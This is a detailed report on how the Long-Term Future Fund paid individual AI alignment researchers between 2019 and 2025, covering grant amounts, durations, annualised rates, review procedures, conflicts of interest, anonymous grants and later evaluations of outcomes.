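# Long-Term Future Fund grants to individual alignment researchers: amounts, durations, renewals and stated reasons, 2019 to 2025

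## How the fund paid individuals, and what its public records contain

The Long-Term Future Fund was a charitable fund that made small grants to improve humanity's long-run prospects, mainly by reducing the risk of global catastrophes. It ran from 2017 to 2026 and focused on artificial intelligence in its later years. Much of its AI funding went to individuals working independently on AI alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems safe and getting them to do what people intend. These grants usually paid for six to twelve months.

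The fund was one of four grantmaking funds in EA Funds, which grew out of effective altruism. People in that movement try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. When EA Funds announced a successor in August 2026, it reported that the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The average grant was roughly $42,000, but that includes grants for biosecurity projects, conferences and new organisations as well as grants to researchers.

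The Long-Term Future Fund got its money from individual donors and larger philanthropies. In 2023 it told donors that about 40% of its funding had historically come from one foundation, Open Philanthropy. All donations went to grantees, and separate fundraising covered the running costs. The fund evened out its spending over months but generally not over years, so what it could offer a researcher depended a good deal on recent donations.

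Fund managers decided who received grants, and most of them also had another job. In a public question session in December 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund described them as volunteers. Asya Bergal became chair in February 2021, and in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) she put their usual commitment at three to ten hours a week; EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee. The arrangement was partly deliberate. The fund's departing lead wrote in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that it had relied on the judgement of people who spent most of their time on the sort of work they wanted grantees to do. It also made responses slower. Bergal reported a median response time of 29 days for January 2022 to April 2023 and a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole history, and she thought part-time managers with no line of accountability struggled to keep deadlines.

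### From application to payment

An application took less than an hour, according to EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project*, and grants ranged from $1,000 to $500,000. In 2020 the fund took applications in three rounds, with around 50 in each. In 2021 it began to accept them at any time. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) announced the change in *July 2021*, one of the fund's payout reports, which are its published accounts of the grants it made.

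The chair assigned each application to one fund manager, the "principal investigator", who weighed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average exceeded a threshold. That threshold varied between 2.0 and 2.5 for most of the fund's history and rose to 2.9 after July 2023. Managers with a conflict of interest could recuse themselves, as Evan Hubinger did from the vote on one alignment grant (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021). By 2023, most applications went to just one manager, and Bergal reviewed them second. She described the change as one from "lively epistemic forum" to "solitary grantmaking machine".

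The same manager also proposed the amount. Caleb Parikh, then director of EA Funds, described the usual method in an appendix to the fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). The manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry where they planned to work, and took about 70% of that. If the applicant's request was close to this figure, the fund paid the request. If not, the manager might adjust it, and was more willing to lower it than raise it, and the chair and the director then reviewed the amount. A small grant in the record may therefore simply reflect a small request.

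Once approved, a grant went through a legal check. EA Funds, a project inside a larger charity (Effective Ventures in 2023 and the Centre for Effective Altruism by the end), published very little about this step. The clearest outline comes from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a sister fund with some of the same managers. Its *Our grantmaking process* says that approved grants go on to other reviewers for due diligence. EA Funds' application page also has a question about the deadline for completing due diligence once the managers have recommended a grant, so the order was probably the same. *Closing the LTFF* lists grants to individuals among the legally complex grants, many of which took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the host charity.

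In 2021 the managers approved $50,000 for six months of general research by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, but then passed the grant to a private funder because open-ended research might fall outside what a charity could legally support. EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021) still lists the grant, with a note. Three of the grants that Bergal and colleagues explained at length in 2023 had been approved but were still unpaid at the time of writing.

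### What a stipend had to cover

The fund called most of these payments stipends and sometimes, especially in earlier years, salaries. "Salary" is misleading because an employer who pays a researcher $100,000 also pays for a share of payroll tax, a desk, a computer, accounting and often health insurance. A person on a stipend had to pay for most of this from the grant, along with rent and food. Parikh lists health insurance, office space and operations support in an appendix among the things the fund did not provide, and adds that a stipend often gave less financial security than a job. The fund still expected most grantees to work full-time.

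Oliver Habryka, one of the longest-serving fund managers, thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more than employees to make up for insurance, payroll tax and administration. Under the 70% rule, a hypothetical applicant who could earn $150,000 in industry would get a stipend of $105,000. By Habryka's estimate, that is worth about as much as a salary of $75,000 to $87,500. A manager who agreed with him might have raised the stipend to compensate, but the published lists don't show which managers did so for which grants.

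A commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 question session worked through the US tax rules for his own project. He concluded that going through an institution would take more grant money than self-employment for the same take-home pay, because employers' payroll tax roughly matches self-employment tax and institutions also charge overheads. He warned that the answer might differ by country and income. His calculation is compatible with Habryka's, because the costs exist either way and a stipend figure includes them, unlike a salary figure.

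A commenter on the forum copy of the 2023 report (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023) also questioned the use of industry pay as the benchmark, asking why the fund did not match academic pay when so many grantees did academic-looking research. Another commenter replied that much of professors' compensation comes as prestige and tenure, which the fund could not offer.

Equipment costs also make the grant amounts harder to interpret. Some grants included equipment along with other expenses, such as Darryl Wright's 2022 grant of $150,000 for one year, which covered a stipend, travel and equipment for two AI safety projects. Others paid only for equipment, such as the $4,099 Peter Barnett received in June 2022.

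### Payout reports and the grants database

Two public sources record the grants. The older is the series of payout reports. A typical 2019 report lists recipients, amounts and a one-sentence purpose for each grant, usually in the applicant's own words, followed by writeups in which a fund manager gives reasons. The manager most enthusiastic about a grant normally wrote it up, and by 2021 the fund was showing its reports to grantees before publication. A writeup is therefore closer to a supporter's case than an independent assessment, although Habryka included plenty of reservations in many of his.

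The fund explained its grants in less detail as it grew. Habryka (2019) gave at least a short reason for each of the 15 grants in the November 2019 round. The report for January 2022 to April 2023 covers 327 grants and includes 15 longer writeups, only three of which concern a single researcher paid for technical alignment work. Bergal had stopped requiring detailed reports because applications were overwhelming the managers. She hoped the managers would keep publishing their reasons voluntarily, but later admitted that this was never going to happen without her encouragement.

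The database became the main public record of grants in October 2022, when EA Funds' project lead announced it in the forum post *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database* (calebp, 2022). Each entry lists the fund, the grantee, the amount and a short project summary. EA Funds' *Grants Database* holds 1,591 grants made between 2017 and 2025 across all four funds, and users can sort them by date, fund, amount or grantee. It is more complete than the reports but much less informative, because it doesn't give the reasons for each grant.

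Neither source listed duration as a standard item, so it appears only where someone wrote it into the purpose line or the writeup, and the two do not always match. For example, Joseph Bloom, who studied the inner workings of a type of neural network called a decision transformer, received $50,000 in February 2023. The heading above his writeup gives no duration, but the table further down gives six months. The lists also omit how much each grantee asked for and the names of rejected applicants. Bergal and colleagues did publish an acceptance rate of 37.4% for all applications, or 50% excluding those the managers turned down at first glance.

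Grant dates are approximate because the reports define them differently. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists a payout date of April 2, while the 2023 report dates its grants by the month of decision. A gap of a few weeks between two grants to the same person therefore means little.

### Grants without names

In 2019 the fund publicly named the people it paid. That August the managers withheld the name of someone they had recommended for a grant who then took money from elsewhere, and said they would have published it if the fund had paid. In 2021 EA Funds made public reports explicitly optional. It told individuals and new organisations that declining one would very rarely affect their chances of funding, though it might slightly reduce an established organisation's chances. If the managers were uneasy about using the fund's own money for a private grant, they could ask to forward the application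 to private donors or other large funders.

The fund made the change because several people had said they were not applying because of the reports. In the comments under the announcement, a representative of the fund gave examples such as worry about future job prospects, or a request for mental health support that the applicant did not want widely known. Some donors objected. One said the change made him less likely to give, and another proposed publishing categories and sums without names. The incoming head of EA Funds answered that it referred private grants to private funders, so that donors' money did not go to projects they could not see. This appears to conflict with Bergal's 2023 statement that the fund no longer made some of its grants public.

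According to the 2023 report, 52 grantees, whose grants totaled $1.41 million, asked that their grants not be reported publicly. That was about 11% of what the fund recommended over the sixteen months the report covers. The managers referred two further grants, worth $501,000, to other funders. Dozens of rows in the grants table list the recipient as "Anonymous" but still give an amount, a month and a purpose. One is for $80,000 in September 2022, for a year of full-time alignment research. A commenter who sorted the anonymous grants by size found that most were for $30,000 or less, though the larger ones made up most of the money.

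An anonymous row is nearly as useful as a named one for comparing amounts, but nobody outside the fund can link it to an earlier grant. Any count of renewals from the public record is therefore a minimum.

### Totals that disagree

The printed totals need checking against the lists of grants. The November 2019 page gives a total of $466,000 at the top and $471,000 below the list. The fifteen grants add up to $466,000, so the second figure is wrong.

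Two public versions of the August 2019 grants give different totals. EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019), on the fund's own site, gives $415,697, which matches the sum of its thirteen grants. The version that the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gives $439,197, but its listed grants add up to only $409,197. Neither version explains the $30,000 gap. One difference between the lists is a grant to Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg for writing fiction, which is $20,000 on the site and $13,500 on the forum. Neither error affects a grant to an alignment researcher, so it is better to work from individual grants and treat the published totals with suspicion.

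### Which grants count, and the annualised rate

This report counts a grant as one to an individual alignment researcher if the fund paid a person in their own name for technical work on making AI systems safe. That includes students and people learning the skills for such work, though upskilling grants funded training rather than research and need separate treatment. It excludes grants to organisations and grants for AI policy, for events, or for equipment or travel alone. Four of the fifteen grants on the November 2019 list qualify. They went to Vojtěch Kovařík, John Wentworth, Daniel Demski and Joe Collman, who together received $113,000, or 24% of the round. Tegan McCaslin, on the same list, is a borderline case because she studied AI forecasting and strategy rather than technical safety, but her grant is a useful comparison as an early example of repeat funding.

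Dividing a grant's amount by its length in months and multiplying by twelve gives an annualised rate, which can be used to compare grants of different lengths. For example, a five-month grant of $30,000 would pay $6,000 a month, or $72,000 annualised. This rate may be well above what the researcher earned that year, since the next grant could come late or not at all.

Several kinds of grant distort the figure:

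- Magdalena Wache's $62,040 for nine months in 2022 works out at $82,720 a year, but the work was part-time.
- Lucius Bushnaq's $72,560 for six months in 2023 supported two people, so each person's share is half.
- Vanessa Kosoy's $100,000 over two years comes to $50,000 a year and covered only half her stipend, with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, paying the rest.

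For some other grants, the annual rate can't be calculated because the purpose line doesn't include a duration. Charlie Steiner, for example, received $50,000 in January 2022 to research value learning, the problem of getting an AI system to learn what people want. The annual rate would be $100,000 if the grant covered six months, or $50,000 if it covered a year.

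## First grants of $10,000 to $30,000 to independent researchers in 2019

Missing durations are a particular problem with the small grants the fund made in 2019. Eight of them, totaling $170,000, went to people doing conceptual research on AI alignment or learning the skills for it. The managers published an amount and a topic for each of the eight, but not the total number of months it covered.

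| Round | Researcher | Amount | Fund manager | Published detail on timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Nikhil Kunapuli | $30,000 | Alex Zhu | None |
| April | Anand Srinivasan | $30,000 | Alex Zhu | None |
| April | David Girardo | $30,000 | Alex Zhu | None |
| April | Orpheus Lummis | $10,000 | Oliver Habryka | Before a PhD |
| August | Alexander Siegenfeld | $20,000 | Alex Zhu | None |
| August | Joar Skalse | $10,000 | Oliver Habryka | During and between university terms |
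| November | Daniel Demski | $30,000 | Oliver Habryka | A plan for the first few months |
| November | Joe Collman | $10,000 | Oliver Habryka | None |

Zhu described all four of his grants as "deconfusion" research, which tries to clarify the basic concepts of AI safety before anyone builds on them. Kunapuli wanted to learn from biology how a system can explore safely and cope with unfamiliar conditions. He was struck that most mutations don't kill the organism or collapse its ecosystem, although both are enormously complex. Srinivasan hoped to prove what a given AI system can and cannot represent, based on its design and training. Zhu gave the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that can "think" only about board patterns and future moves, and so cannot plan a takeover. Girardo was looking for the basic elements of hierarchical abstractions, and Siegenfeld, a physics PhD student at MIT,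 wanted better ways to describe complex systems at several scales.

Habryka's four grantees had more varied plans. Lummis and Skalse wanted to improve their machine learning skills. Collman planned to do the same while studying AI safety via debate, a proposal for training AI systems by having them argue against each other. Demski was working on the foundations of decision theory. He started with an agent that has preferences over its actions in each possible world, and tried to derive a single set of probabilities and values from those preferences.

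### Amounts without months

Three of the writeups include some information about timing, but not enough to calculate an annualised rate. Lummis intended to study before starting a PhD, with no start date given. Skalse was about to begin the final year of a four-year Oxford degree, and his grant might have covered all or only part of that year. He also wanted computing power and conference travel, so the $10,000 was not only for living costs. Demski's application, as Habryka quoted it, covers only what he would do first.

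Grants of $30,000 were meant to cover different lengths of time. In the August round, EA Funds listed $30,000 for David Manheim, who proposed two to three months of work on how companies and governments affect existential risk. It also listed $30,000 for Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, whose grant Zhu expected to last about a year and a half. Manheim's annualised rate is therefore $120,000 to $180,000, and Gietelink Oldenziel's is $20,000. The annualised rates for Kunapuli, Srinivasan, Girardo and Demski are unknown.

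The $10,000 grants to Lummis, Skalse and Collman may reflect the fund's minimum grant as much as the cost of the work. In comments on the forum copy of the April report (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019), Habryka gave $10,000 as the minimum. He estimated that each grant cost the host charity roughly $2,000 in overhead, which made very small grants hard to justify. No grant in the three 2019 rounds was below $10,000. One commenter objected that the minimum encouraged people to ask for more than they needed.

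### What the money could be spent on

Habryka often wrote about how he hoped a grantee would use the money, but the introduction to his writeups in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) explains that these hopes were not conditions. The only restrictions were that the money go "in some fashion" to the project the person had applied for, and that the grantee meet any legal requirements of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that made the payments. Zhu published no separate conditions for his grants.

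In practice, the managers could be flexible about what counted as "the project". Habryka told Manheim to feel free to work on whatever he thought best, because he trusted Manheim's judgement more than he liked the proposal. Similarly, Connor Flexman received $20,000 in April to work with another researcher, but Habryka wanted him to feel comfortable pursuing other research if the collaboration turned out badly.

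In the same round, the managers recommended $20,000 for Lauren Lee, who wanted to reduce burnout among people working on existential risk. The charity refused because the request did not meet its legal requirements for grants to individuals. It later rejected a revised version as outside the fund's historical scope, and a private donor funded the grant instead.

### Conversations, references and a promised assessment

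Zhu gave almost identical reasons for his three April grants. He found each person's research directions promising and learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also recommended Girardo to him. Zhu added that MIRI researchers would assess the quality of all three grantees' work.

He made much the same case for Siegenfeld in August. Siegenfeld's technical ability and clear thinking had impressed him, and Benson-Tilsen had again recommended funding. Siegenfeld planned to publish a paper, which MIRI researchers would evaluate to help him decide what to do next.

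MIRI's involvement made sense, since few other people in 2019 worked on questions this abstract, but it was not a fully independent check. A MIRI researcher had recommended two of the four people whose work MIRI was to assess, and the fund gave MIRI $50,000 in the April round. Zhu published no criteria or deadline for the assessments, and the November report includes no results from them.

Habryka relied on a wider range of evidence. Skalse had co-written a paper on "mesa-optimisers", AI systems that, during training, develop their own internal search for ways to meet a goal. Habryka thought it was probably the second most important piece of writing on alignment in the previous twelve months. He did not know exactly what Skalse had contributed, but believed that nearly all the authors had done a significant share of the work. Skalse's was the only one of the eight grants for which the main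 evidence was a published work that donors could read.

The evidence for Demski came mostly from people who knew him. He had attended MIRI's summer programmes in 2017 and 2018, and several researchers told Habryka they were excited about the ideas he had developed there. Collman's grant depended even more on other people's judgement. Habryka recommended it "mostly on the basis of referrals and testimonials", and because David Krueger, an alignment researcher, would guide the project. Habryka trusted Krueger largely because Krueger had worked with many people he trusted, and he thought the small sum was worth the risk.

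Of the April grants, Habryka felt least confident about the one to Lummis. The fund had already paid Lummis to run an AI safety event in Montreal, and participants had liked it. Habryka had heard generally positive reviews of Lummis but had not looked into them, and with slightly more time he would have arranged a longer conversation. He supported the grant because he thought people entering conventional machine learning research needed time to study safety first, or they might go straight into making AI more capable, which he considered harmful. He was also comfortable with fewer checks because the grant was the smallest of the round and seemed unlikely to do damage.

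### Why personal knowledge counted for so much

The grants probably tilted towards people the managers already knew of, mainly because the managers lacked time to assess other applicants. Habryka estimated that a manager who had only an application form needed at least five more hours, and often ten, to interview the applicant, collect references and study the plan. Without that work, he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. The fund had received about 100 applications in the April round, and he admitted that some with plans that looked good were rejected because he had no time to assess the applicant.

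Applicants did not have to know a manager personally. Habryka had never dealt directly with about six of the fourteen grantees he wrote up in April. A referral from someone the managers trusted, or a record of good public discussion, helped. Several commenters on the April thread still found this troubling. One wanted a fund where knowing a grantmaker was not a key part of getting a grant. Another thought the fund should appoint only managers who had time to vet strangers, and suggested judging proposals without names if the managers could not vet strangers properly. Habryka replied that nearly all of the few people with a record of good judgement in this area had other full-time jobs.

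A single manager could also have a lot of influence over a round. Partway through the April round, the managers adopted a system that let each of them direct 15% of the budget mostly at their own discretion, unless a colleague vetoed the grant. Their recommendations that round came to $923,150, so 15% would have been about $138,000, enough to cover Zhu's three grants, which totaled $90,000. But Habryka did not say which grants were made this way, and he reported that the earlier system of collective votes had produced nearly the same list. Under that system, almost every successful grant had at least two strong supporters.

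In the forum discussion *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest* (2019), a commenter pointed out that most of the independent safety researchers on the April and August grant lists had little or no online presence. The commenter would rather have funded people who posted useful work in public, such as John Wentworth. Another commenter, who was about to apply, was sceptical of paying people for private research that they never wrote up. Habryka also preferred applicants who took part in public discussion, but few of them had applied. Some grants had instead come from Zhu's networking among people interested in alignment.

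Habryka had made a related point in his August writeups. He had ideas for projects he would rather have funded, but his role was mainly to choose among the applications, and he had little time to help improve them. Many of the successful applications had passed "a moderate bar for quality" and were among the only ones of a kind he thought important. One example was Lummis's Montreal event. He liked the idea and could imagine better-qualified organisers, but they had not applied. He guessed that the August round was about 25% less cost-effective than April's, though he still thought it a much better use of money than most of donors' alternatives. A 2019 grant therefore shows only that the managers preferred the project to the other available uses of the money. Zhu's networking, however, gave at least one manager some influence over who applied.

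### Two disclosed ties

Zhu knew two of his four grantees long before he evaluated their research. He and Srinivasan had co-founded an enterprise software company, where Srinivasan managed six engineers for two years as chief technology officer. Zhu and Siegenfeld had been friends since they were undergraduates at MIT. Zhu disclosed both connections. In April he mentioned the company as part of Srinivasan's work history, and in August he labelled the friendship a potential conflict of interest.

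The managers had an informal procedure for handling a manager's connection to an applicant. Someone noted the connection in their shared spreadsheet, and the others decided whether that manager should withdraw from the vote. Up to August 2019, they had always accepted the manager's own view on whether to withdraw. If that manager's vote had affected the outcome, they described the connection in the writeup and sometimes added a second opinion. Habryka wrote one for Stag Lynn, another of Zhu's August grantees, who had been living with Zhu. Srinivasan's and Siegenfeld's writeups have no second opinion.

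Running a company with someone for two years can teach a manager a lot about how they work, and may well provide better evidence than an interview. But it is weaker evidence of whether they can do original research in a new field, and affection or loyalty can distort the manager's judgment in ways the manager may not notice. Donors could not check that judgment either. Siegenfeld at least had Benson-Tilsen's recommendation, but Srinivasan's writeup cites no outside reference. The public case for his grant consisted of his past work, Zhu's opinion and an assessment that had not yet happened.

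The fund later added managers who could evaluate this kind of research themselves. The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020 grants* (2020) introduced two with backgrounds in AI safety and strategy: Asya Bergal, who later chaired the fund, and Adam Gleave, a PhD candidate working on technical safety at Berkeley. The fund had sought new managers because it wanted to assess applications for such research more carefully, and it also cited Zhu's departure early in 2020.

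### How the early grants turned out

The fund had no regular way of finding out what its grantees achieved. In 2019 Habryka expected to review past grants when grantees reapplied, because the managers lacked time for anything more. He thought this would cover a good number of them, but it would miss anyone who did not reapply.

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), an outside evaluation by Nuño Sempere, covers the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere briefly searched Google and two forums that alignment researchers use, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, then judged how each project had gone. He contacted few people and aimed to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time.

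| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40% and found it intuitively disappointing, though he thought it might be about right for a fund that took risks in the hope of a few big successes. In his table, however, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, or 65% if the six he could find little about are excluded. He also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. Including them in the total gives 11 successes out of 28, or 39%, which may explain his lower figure.

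We can learn very little about the eight researchers from the evaluation. It ended with the April round, so it could include at most Kunapuli, Srinivasan, Girardo and Lummis. Sempere also kept nearly all the individual ratings private, because a harsh and possibly mistaken public verdict could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. The two he published were for a maker of videos about AI and a community centre in Moscow.

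The large "very little information" group is also hard to interpret, especially for researchers who seldom posted online. Sempere at first took silence as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of these grants, he found that people had produced work but hadn't published it, or had put it where it was hard to find. He also noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. Selecting for such experience would favour applicants who could afford to start unpaid, a drawback Sempere acknowledged only by saying that the approach "has tradeoffs".

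## Grants of a year or more for people entering the field, 2019 to 2021

The fund gave some early grantees enough money for a year or longer even though they had little or no experience of alignment research. Four such grants have a published length: those to Stag Lynn and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel in August 2019, Vojtěch Kovařík in November 2019 and Adam Shimi in May 2021. Their annualised rates range from $20,000 to $60,000.

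### Lynn and Gietelink Oldenziel

Lynn received $23,000 for a year of general preparation. He planned to improve his programming, theoretical neuroscience and game theory, get to know people who worked on existential risk, and help at summer camps for talented school students. He might also work unpaid as an assistant to someone busy, or try to introduce "certificates of impact", which were meant to help funders with different values coordinate and to show more clearly who had contributed to a project. In EA Funds' published writeup, Alex Zhu argued that this plan would do more to reduce existential risk than finishing an undergraduate degree or taking a full-time job.

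Zhu mostly cited evidence of Lynn's general ability. Lynn had won a gold medal in the 2015 Latvian mathematics olympiad and had tried with two others to start an effective altruism group in Latvia. Oliver Habryka gave a second opinion because Lynn had stayed with Zhu; the stay lasted about six weeks and included odd jobs. Habryka considered olympiad success one of the best available predictors of whether someone would make progress on the core problems of AI safety, and he credited Lynn with helping the camps find strong participants. Neither manager named an adviser for the year. The only published doubt came from Zhu, who said he did not yet know which projects Lynn would pursue.

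A plan as open as Lynn's might have been harder to fund from February 2021, when EA Funds (2021) told applicants that, for legal reasons, it probably couldn't fund a list of possible projects, or self-development with no direct connection to the common good. Self-study was still eligible, so Lynn might have qualified, but EA Funds would probably have asked him to settle on one plan first.

Gietelink Oldenziel had a narrower subject and closer supervision. He received $30,000 to study self-reference, which includes the question of how a system can reason about itself, using type theory, category theory and other very abstract mathematics. MIRI had already offered him an internship, and the grant would support him after the internship ended. He was to report regularly to MIRI researchers and get their feedback. Zhu, who published no doubts about the grant, relied on the internship offer and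 on his own conversations with Gietelink Oldenziel, whose research taste and clarity of thought impressed him.

He also gave no reason for the amount, and the grant's length was his own estimate of how long the money would last. If the money lasted only a year, the annualised rate was $30,000, not $20,000.

### Kovařík

Kovařík had done research in mathematics and game theory and had just finished an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University. He received $43,000 to spend a year visiting research organisations and trying out ideas, with the aim of working on AI safety full-time. The only evidence Habryka gave was that an FHI researcher had said Kovařík seemed to have done well there. Habryka did not name the organisations or an adviser, and he mentioned no doubts.

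The lack of doubts probably reflects the length of the writeup more than Habryka's confidence. The managers were busy with restructuring and fundraising that autumn, and he promised more detailed explanations within a few weeks. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), he explained that the pandemic had disrupted those plans and put only about a 40% chance on producing longer writeups for that round or the next.

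### Gleave's reasons for funding Shimi

Adam Gleave explained the $60,000 grant to Shimi much more fully. Shimi had completed a PhD in 2020 on the theory of distributed computing, the study of how separate computers can work together. He had been working with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at MIRI, since mid-2020, and wanted a year to continue the collaboration and move into AI research.

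Shimi's main project was to formalise "goal-directedness", roughly the degree to which a system acts as though it is pursuing a goal. Gleave found this promising because vague language often causes confusion in AI safety. According to EA Funds, he doubted that anyone would find a definition everyone accepted, but he thought the attempt could expose hidden assumptions and eventually lead to a clearer account of the different kinds of goal-directedness.

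Shimi had already written a literature review on the topic, which Gleave thought was an excellent introduction. Gleave believed universities and large AI companies gave people too little reason to do such "research distillation". He was less sure that AI safety needed much of it yet, since the field was still fairly small.

Gleave set a high bar for long grants to independent researchers because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. He had made a similar point in September 2020, when the Long-Term Future Fund published his reasons for giving Joe Collman a second grant. Three things reassured him about Shimi:

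- Shimi's PhD had given him research experience, so he was more likely to make progress without much oversight.
- Hubinger was spending about an hour a week on informal mentoring, which Gleave thought would provide accountability and an independent perspective.
- Shimi wanted to work at an organisation in the long run, but the pandemic had made it particularly hard to find a position.

Gleave concluded that it was reasonable to support Shimi for a year while he looked for a job. This is the nearest he came to explaining the grant's length, and it concerns the job market more than the time the research would take. He gave no reason for the $60,000 and set no test of success or condition for renewal. Later in 2021 he said a little more about a three-month grant of $14,125 to someone using the pseudonym Gurkenglas, who wanted to build a tool for understanding the parts of a neural network. He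 wrote that the project seemed worth renewing "if the results show promise".

Gleave's main doubt about Shimi was his research record. Shimi's papers on distributed computing had only six citations between them, and his work on AI safety was too recent for Gleave to be confident that it suited him better. But the papers had all appeared at reasonable conferences, including one that Gleave understood to be among the best in the field. Gleave did not know the subject well enough to judge the papers, so he relied mainly on Shimi's newer writing about AI. That seems sensible, since citations are a weak guide to someone who finished a PhD only a year earlier and is changing fields.

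Some people thought Gleave's bar was too high. In the comments on a June 2021 announcement by EA Funds, one person pointed to Nuño Sempere's evaluation, in which independent researchers seemed to have done better than organisations, though the sample was small. A fund manager replied that almost no other funder had supported as many independent researchers. The worry was that some people get stuck in independent research and waste years when they could have done better elsewhere. The critic then suggested telling grantees they could stop at any time and return the remaining money. The manager thought the fund had done this a few times, but was not confident without checking the records.

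### The recusal and the later top-up

Hubinger was also a guest manager of the fund that spring, but he took no part in the vote or final discussion on Shimi's grant. Zhu, however, had written the case for Lynn's grant himself. Between the two grants, some donors asked in a survey how the fund dealt with conflicts of interest, and in September 2020 the fund said EA Funds intended to have stricter rules for grants to managers' personal acquaintances.

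In the second half of 2021 the fund gave Shimi another $17,355, because he was short of money and thought he could be more productive with more of it. If he spent both grants within the original year, he had $77,355 for that year, 29% more than the first grant alone. EA Funds lists the top-up among the grants that Hubinger evaluated, with no recusal note. Hubinger may have stopped mentoring Shimi by then, but this is unclear from the published explanation.

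### Other stipends of 2020 and 2021

The managers also published the lengths of several other alignment stipends in this period, of which Lee Sharkey's is the closest to the four above. He wanted to spend the year before his PhD looking for ways to monitor an AI agent's internal processes while it was running, so that people could notice and respond to undesirable behaviour. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020), Asya Bergal wrote that she had read some of his preliminary work and found it interesting, and that the safety researchers she consulted thought the direction potentially promising. She was not sure that dynamical systems analysis, a method Sharkey had encountered during his master's degree, would scale up to real-time monitoring.

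Benedikt Hoeltgen received funding to work for ten months with Sören Mindermann and Jan Brauner in Yarin Gal's machine learning group at Oxford. Gleave expected the experience to help him get into a leading PhD programme. A year earlier, Charlie Rogers-Smith had asked for a year of funding to work with the same people and received $7,900. The managers thought Gal was better placed to judge that proposal and understood that his group could pay for it, so they offered only enough to give Rogers-Smith time to arrange that funding or find something else.

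Aysajan Eziz's nine-month grant funded an apprenticeship with John Wentworth. Habryka had little information about Eziz and relied on his own high opinion of Wentworth's research. Hubinger similarly deferred to Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, when he recommended funding James Bernardi to work with Cohen. Bergal and colleagues reported that Hubinger preferred to let Cohen choose his own collaborators. Bernardi was replacing someone who had left the project.

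| Report | Researcher | Amount | Length | Annualised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Stag Lynn | $23,000 | 1 year | $23,000 |
| August 2019 | Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | $30,000 | About 18 months | $20,000 |
| November 2019 | Vojtěch Kovařík | $43,000 | 1 year | $43,000 |
| November 2020 | Lee Sharkey | $44,668 | About 1 year | $44,668 |
| May 2021 | Adam Shimi | $60,000 | 1 year | $60,000 |
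| July 2021 | James Bernardi | $28,320 | 8 months | $42,480 |
| December 2021 | Benedikt Hoeltgen | $19,020 | 10 months | $22,824 |
| December 2021 | Aysajan Eziz | $45,000 | 9 months | $60,000 |
| December 2021 | Gurkenglas | $14,125 | 3 months | $56,500 |
| December 2021 | Anonymous | $90,000 | 6 months | $180,000 |

The table omits several of the larger grants because the managers did not state their length. Tushant Jha received $40,000 in April 2020 to visit organisations and move into research on alignment and long-term strategy. Habryka recommended the grant mostly on strong references, since Jha had published little. He also relied on references for Vanessa Kosoy's $100,000 grant in November 2020, because he could not fully understand her mathematical research agenda. Almost all the researchers he consulted thought it worth pursuing. Alex Flint's $80,000 grant in July 2021 was based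 on work that Habryka had read himself and considered among the best by any independent researcher.

### Why the rates differ

The four main grants are far too few to show that stipends rose over time, although in date order they appear to triple in under two years. They also come from the minority of grants with a published length. Zhu recommended the two lowest in the same round and left the fund early in 2020, so a change of manager could explain the difference as easily as a change over time. The other stipends do not fit a steady rise. Hoeltgen's rate at the end of 2021 was slightly below Lynn's in 2019, and the anonymous researcher in the same report received almost eight times as much per month as Hoeltgen.

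Experience probably explains some of the difference in grant amounts. Lynn had not finished his first degree, Shimi had a PhD, and Bergal described the anonymous researcher as having a strong track record in alignment. But Sharkey, who had not started a PhD, received slightly more than Kovařík, who had worked as a researcher.

A grant may be only part of the recipient's income. In August 2019 the fund gave Mindermann $36,982 to supplement a doctoral stipend of £15,000 a year. Habryka expected the money to last about two years. That is $18,491 a year, less than any stipend in the table, but Mindermann's total income was much higher because of the doctoral stipend. The managers did not mention savings or part-time work for the four main grantees, so their total incomes are unknown.

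Living costs also vary widely between cities, and the managers did not say where Lynn, Gietelink Oldenziel or Shimi would live. Kovařík's year of visits may have involved travel costs that the others did not have. The sums requested are unpublished, but differences between them could explain some of the gaps.

### From fixed rounds to rolling applications

A person living on a stipend needed a decision on the next one before the money ran out. Until June 2021, whether it came in time depended heavily on the fund's application deadlines. In February 2021, EA Funds had published six deadlines running to October 2022, 14 to 18 weeks apart, with decisions due 26 days after each. Under that schedule, someone who missed the October 2021 deadline by a day might have had to wait five months for an answer, unless the fund managers agreed to treat the application as urgent.

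This calendar suited year-long grants better than short ones. A researcher who received a year's money on April 2, 2021 could apply again the following February, with ten months of work to show, and hear by March 4, four weeks before the money would run out. With six months' money, they would have had to apply by June 13, after only ten weeks of work, or wait for the October deadline and get a decision almost four weeks after their funding ended.

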